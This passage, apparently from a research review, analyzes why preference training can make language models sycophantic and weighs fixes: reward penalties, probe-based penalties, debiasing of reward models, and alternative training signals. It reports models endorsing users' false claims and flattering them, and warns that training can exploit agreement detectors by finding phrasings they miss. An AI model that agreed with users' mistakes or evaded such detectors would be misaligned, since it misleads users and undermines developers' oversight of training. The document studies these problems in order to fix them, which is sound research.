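Blank and colleagues then tested Shapira and colleagues' explanation. They had a language model score agreement in all of the roughly 260,000 pairs without telling it which response was chosen. In the 3,761 mixed pairs with a false stance, the agreeing response was chosen only 10.6 percent of the time. If that rate held on every pair, the mixed-pair bias would be about −2.1, strongly against agreement. They conclude that the reward model had not learned a general preference for agreement from these labels.

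This is good evidence that a bias toward false stances in the labels did not cause the rise. But the account of optimization could still hold if the reward favors agreement for another reason. If the Qwen pairs had included bare challenges to correct answers, then, given the two models' rates, the agreeing response would have come from the larger model, and so been chosen, in about 96 percent of pairs where only one response agreed. DPO may have learned a broad preference for responses like those of Qwen3-32B and extended it to challenges that the data never contained. Theorem 4 cannot describe that kind of transfer because it handles one prompt at a time.

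Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect in the same OLMo 3 checkpoints, with the SycEval rate rising from 60.5 to 63.8 percent. This is probably because SycEval applies stronger pressure. Its rebuttals propose an answer and then escalate through appeals to authority, arguments and citations, whereas the 11 challenges offer no alternative answer. When Blank and colleagues used challenges that did name a wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5 percent of the time before DPO and 96.7 percent after it, so there was almost no room for an increase.

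All three studies found that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give way. The rate at which it gave way fell from 11.4 to 7.0 percent on the bare challenges that Blank and colleagues used. When they retrained the same SFT model on its original prompts with responses from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27 percent. The direction of change depended on the preference data, as the theory predicts.

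Shapira and colleagues could fairly reply that none of this tests whether human raters are biased. They prove only what follows if raters are biased. For OLMo 3, the preference labels depended on which of two Qwen models wrote each response or on GPT-4.1's judgments, apart from a small synthetic multi-turn set. A GPT-based judge labeled the Tülu 3 data. Results from these two model families therefore can't rule out human preferences as a cause, despite the title of Yang and colleagues' paper.

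Shapira and colleagues present their analysis as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or model-based oversight, which would avoid inheriting raters' biases. Evidence from OLMo 3 weakens this suggestion, because a simple rule of preferring the larger model's response more than doubled the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers.

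## The reward correction and its limits

Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy that keeps human feedback but adjusts the reward fitted to it. They require that, on a false-stance prompt, the trained model endorse the user's mistake no more often than the starting policy did. Many policies meet this requirement, including the starting policy, which has gained nothing from preference training. From these policies, Shapira and colleagues choose the one closest in KL divergence to π*, the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce.

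This is also the best choice under RLHF's KL-penalized objective, since a policy's score drops in proportion to its divergence from π*.

### Deriving the penalty

Shapira and colleagues prove the result with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimizing under a constraint. A shorter argument works when A is always 0 or 1. A policy can diverge from π* in how often it agrees, and in which responses it gives when it agrees or corrects. The cap restricts only how often it agrees, so the solution can choose among agreeing responses, and among corrections, exactly as π* does. This adds no divergence and leaves only the rate of agreement to determine. If π* agrees no more often than the starting policy, it already meets the cap and is the solution. Otherwise, the closest permitted rate is the starting policy's own.

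The remaining step is to find a reward that produces this policy. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreeing by m1/m0, where m1 and m0 are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing response multiplies each of their weights by exp(−βλ), so training now multiplies the odds by exp(−βλ) × m1/m0. The odds stay where they started if this product equals 1, which gives Theorem 6:

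λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(m1/m0)}

Shapira and colleagues can then get the policy they want by running ordinary RLHF with the reward r − λA on false-stance prompts and r on all others.

In the earlier example, the starting policy agrees 30 percent of the time. At β = 0.5, m1/m0 is about 1.22, so λ is about 0.40. The penalty lowers the reward for agreeing from 1 to 0.60, which brings agreement back down from 34 percent to 30. At β = 2, the rare excellent corrections already push agreement down to 7 percent, so λ is 0.

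With the two groups swapped, no penalty is needed at β = 0.5, but at β = 2, reducing agreement from 71 percent to 30 percent requires a penalty of about 0.86. The right penalty depends on β, so a developer who trains harder has to recalculate it.

### What "minimal" means

The correction changes the distribution of responses as little as the cap allows. In the original example at β = 0.5, the corrected policy's divergence from π* is about 0.004. The starting policy also agrees 30 percent of the time, but its divergence is about 0.108, or 25 times as much, because it lacks everything else that RLHF taught the model, including the preference for excellent corrections.

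Every agreeing response gets the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't change their odds relative to one another. The relative odds of responses that correct the user don't change either. This preserves much of what the model learned from raters, but it also preserves any shift toward more fluent defenses of a user's mistake. In the swapped example, one agreeing response in ten has reward 3. Suppose these are the fluent defenses. At β = 2 they make up 98 percent of agreeing responses, with or without the penalty. The corrected model agrees no more often than it did before RLHF, but it gives the user a fluent defense of the mistake 29 percent of the time instead of 3 percent.

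The formula also applies only to KL-penalized training. In the original example, best-of-4 sampling raises agreement to 59 percent. A penalty of 0.40 does not reduce it, because an agreeing response with reward 0.60 still outranks a correction with reward 0. A penalty above 1 ranks agreeing responses last and cuts agreement to less than 1 percent, and no penalty of any size brings it to 30 percent.

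### One penalty for every prompt

Calculating λ for each prompt requires sampling and scoring enough responses to estimate its m1 and m0. Shapira and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding at scale and warn that penalties tuned to individual prompts may not generalize to new ones. They therefore also cap average agreement over the whole set of false-stance prompts, which by the same reasoning gives a single λ for all of them.

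The guarantee now covers only the average. For example, with two equally common prompts at β = 2, RLHF might raise agreement from 30 to 71 percent on the first and lower it from 30 to 7 percent on the second, so average agreement rises from 30 to 39 percent. A shared penalty of about 0.31 brings the average back to 30 percent, but the model still agrees 56 percent of the time on the first prompt and 4 percent on the second. A developer who worried more about some mistakes, such as medical ones, would need a separate cap for those prompts.

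### What the correction requires

The penalty must apply only where the user is wrong. Suppose a model agrees with a correct claim 90 percent of the time and the reward is otherwise neutral. Applying the 0.86 penalty at β = 2 to every prompt would reduce that agreement to 62 percent. Prompts are easy to mislabel, and the paper's own "false-stance" prompts include 1,817 correct guesses. Where developers have a reliable answer key, they could reward correct answers directly, though that would change more of the reward than penalizing agreement does.

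The penalty also needs a way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, a small trained classifier, or a model's internal activations. They warn that any of these will make errors, especially when a response endorses a claim through selective framing, and that training may exploit the errors.

Even a fairly good detector can shift sycophancy into forms it misses. In the swapped example at β = 2, if the detector misses one agreeing response in ten, whatever its reward, the 0.86 penalty lowers agreement only to about 38 percent. Undetected responses also grow from a tenth of agreeing responses to more than a third, because only they escape the penalty. Raising the penalty to about 1.2 would lower total agreement to 30 percent, but the detector would miss more than half of the agreeing responses that remained. This calculation assumes that the detector's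 errors are fixed, but a model in training could also find new phrasings that the detector misses.

Even with a perfect detector, the correction caps sycophancy at the starting policy's rate, so it leaves in place any sycophancy already present after supervised fine-tuning. The derivation does not require this particular cap. Lowering agreement to 10 percent in the original example at β = 0.5 would require a λ of about 3.1, which is more than the difference between the example's best and worst rewards.

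Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction. They write that sycophancy is fairly easy to reduce with a reliable detector, and that the harder question is whether this can be done without losing the other benefits of preference training. The theorem resolves this question only for an idealized policy that can change its behavior on one prompt without affecting any other. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a penalty for endorsing false claims might make it more reluctant to endorse true ones. Shapira and colleagues also leave open how a minimal penalty compares in practice with cruder ones.

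Such effects are also difficult to test for before release. OpenAI reported that its offline evaluations of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

### Penalties and reward models in practice

Penalties of this general form predate the theorem. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize sycophantic responses from a reward model's internal activations. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

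The probe, trained on about 400 labeled examples, classified 94 percent of held-out ones correctly. Training only on opinion questions would have taught it to penalize all agreement, including agreement that the Earth is round. To prevent this, the training set also included questions about the sentiment of movie reviews, and a response counted as sycophantic only if both the user and the model were wrong. This builds the distinction between true and false stances into the probe, whereas Theorem 6 assumes that the developer supplies it separately.

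Papadatos and Freedman tested for flattery by having a language model comment on 300 poems, each of which the user claimed to like or dislike. Comments by Starling-LM, a model already trained with a learned reward, became more positive than neutral ones 70 percent of the time when the user said they liked the poem and 7 percent when they said they disliked it, a gap of 63 points. Papadatos and Freedman then applied best-of-N sampling to OpenChat-3.5, with N up to 32. As N grew, the gap widened when they selected comments with the unmodified UltraRM reward model and narrowed when they used the penalized reward.

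Starling-RM, a reward model trained entirely on AI-generated preferences, narrowed the gap even without the penalty, though adding the penalty narrowed it faster.

Shapira and colleagues describe Papadatos and Freedman's work as empirical validation of a shared penalty. It shows that subtracting a sycophancy score can work, but it does not test Shapira and colleagues' formula. Papadatos and Freedman set λ without using the starting policy's rate of agreement, choosing it so that the penalty varied about 75 percent as much as the reward across responses to the same poem. They also used best-of-N, for which the formula does not hold. Choosing among 32 ready-made responses also gives a model much less opportunity to exploit the probe's errors than training against the probe would.

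Newer reward models still favor agreement on many questions. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models, all near the top of a standard leaderboard, and an older DeBERTa model. They used questions from four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks and kept only those where the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a suggestion from the user. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each reward model favored the suggestion.

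| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

DeBERTa's 63 percent probably overstates how much it favors users' suggestions. Without a suggestion, it ranked the right answer highest on all of these questions, but when the user suggested that answer, it did so only 60 percent of the time, so almost any change to the prompt seems to upset its ranking. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case because it almost always favored the user's answer when it was right and still did so 58 percent of the time when it was wrong. The two Skywork-Qwen models share a training pipeline, and the larger one favored wrong suggestions much less often. This is some evidence that scale helps, though the three older reward models in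 the sycophancy paper did not show this effect.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases from the reward models. They found the direction in each model's activations that best separated biased from unbiased examples, then removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score. This method reduced biases related to response length and expressions of uncertainty, with little effect on general accuracy. For sycophancy, it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. They conclude that the reward models represent agreement along the same direction as useful information.

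This does not necessarily contradict the results with the linear probe. A user's liking for a poem is neither right nor wrong, so the poem test involved no warranted agreement that the penalty could reduce. On factual questions, a penalty based on a single linear direction may well reduce warranted agreement along with unwarranted agreement, which would defeat the purpose of restricting the penalty to false stances.

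### Two other training signals

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) replaces the reward instead of correcting it. It uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that economists developed to elicit honest answers when nobody can check them. After the user has stated an opinion, the model answers the same true/false question 64 times. With each answer, it also estimates how many people would answer "true," which stands in for a prediction about the other 63 responses. A response gets a higher reward if its answer is more common than the group of predictions implied, and also if its own prediction is accurate.

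Suppose the user insists that a false statement is true. Every response includes a prediction that 75 percent of responses will say "true," but only 60 percent do. "True" is less common than predicted and scores log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. "False" scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, even though it is the minority answer. Training therefore favors "false," which the user's pressure had made people expect less often. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and in a large enough group, a sycophantic answer receives a lower reward on average than an honest one.

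On the test set of 100 questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23 to 4 percent, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. The method needs neither a list of false stances nor an agreement detector, but it takes much more computation than the label-based methods it was compared with. It also rewards what the model believes, so it cannot correct a misconception that the model shares with the user. If all 64 responses agree with the user and include confident predictions that the others will too, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. Two of the training runs collapsed in this way.

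*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different signal for personal advice, where often no answer is simply true or false. A frozen copy of the model identifies three other people affected by the user's situation. It then judges whether each of them, and the user, would accept or veto each of ten candidate responses. A variant of DPO trains the model to favor responses that everyone accepts over responses that at least one person vetoes.

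Across four models, this reduced the average rate of endorsing users who said they intended to do harm from 34.4 to 3.4 percent. On general requests for advice, the gap between the models' and human respondents' endorsement rates shrank from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. When the models read each side's account of the same conflict, they cleared both narrators in 26.6 percent of cases, down from 62.9 percent. A standard test showed no loss in the ability to follow instructions. On one dataset of interpersonal conflicts, however, the main model trained this way became more likely to blame users whom Reddit readers had judged not to be at fault.

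Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained a model to prefer neutral responses. This is relevant to the agreement penalty because A is 0 for both evasive responses and corrections. When users described harmful plans, the model explicitly endorsed or criticized them in only 0.6 percent of its responses, compared with 85.5 percent for the model trained on the stakeholders' judgments. But it was much more likely to validate users' feelings and accept their framing. When a user admitted cheating on a girlfriend, it replied that "your feelings are valid" and did not address the cheating.
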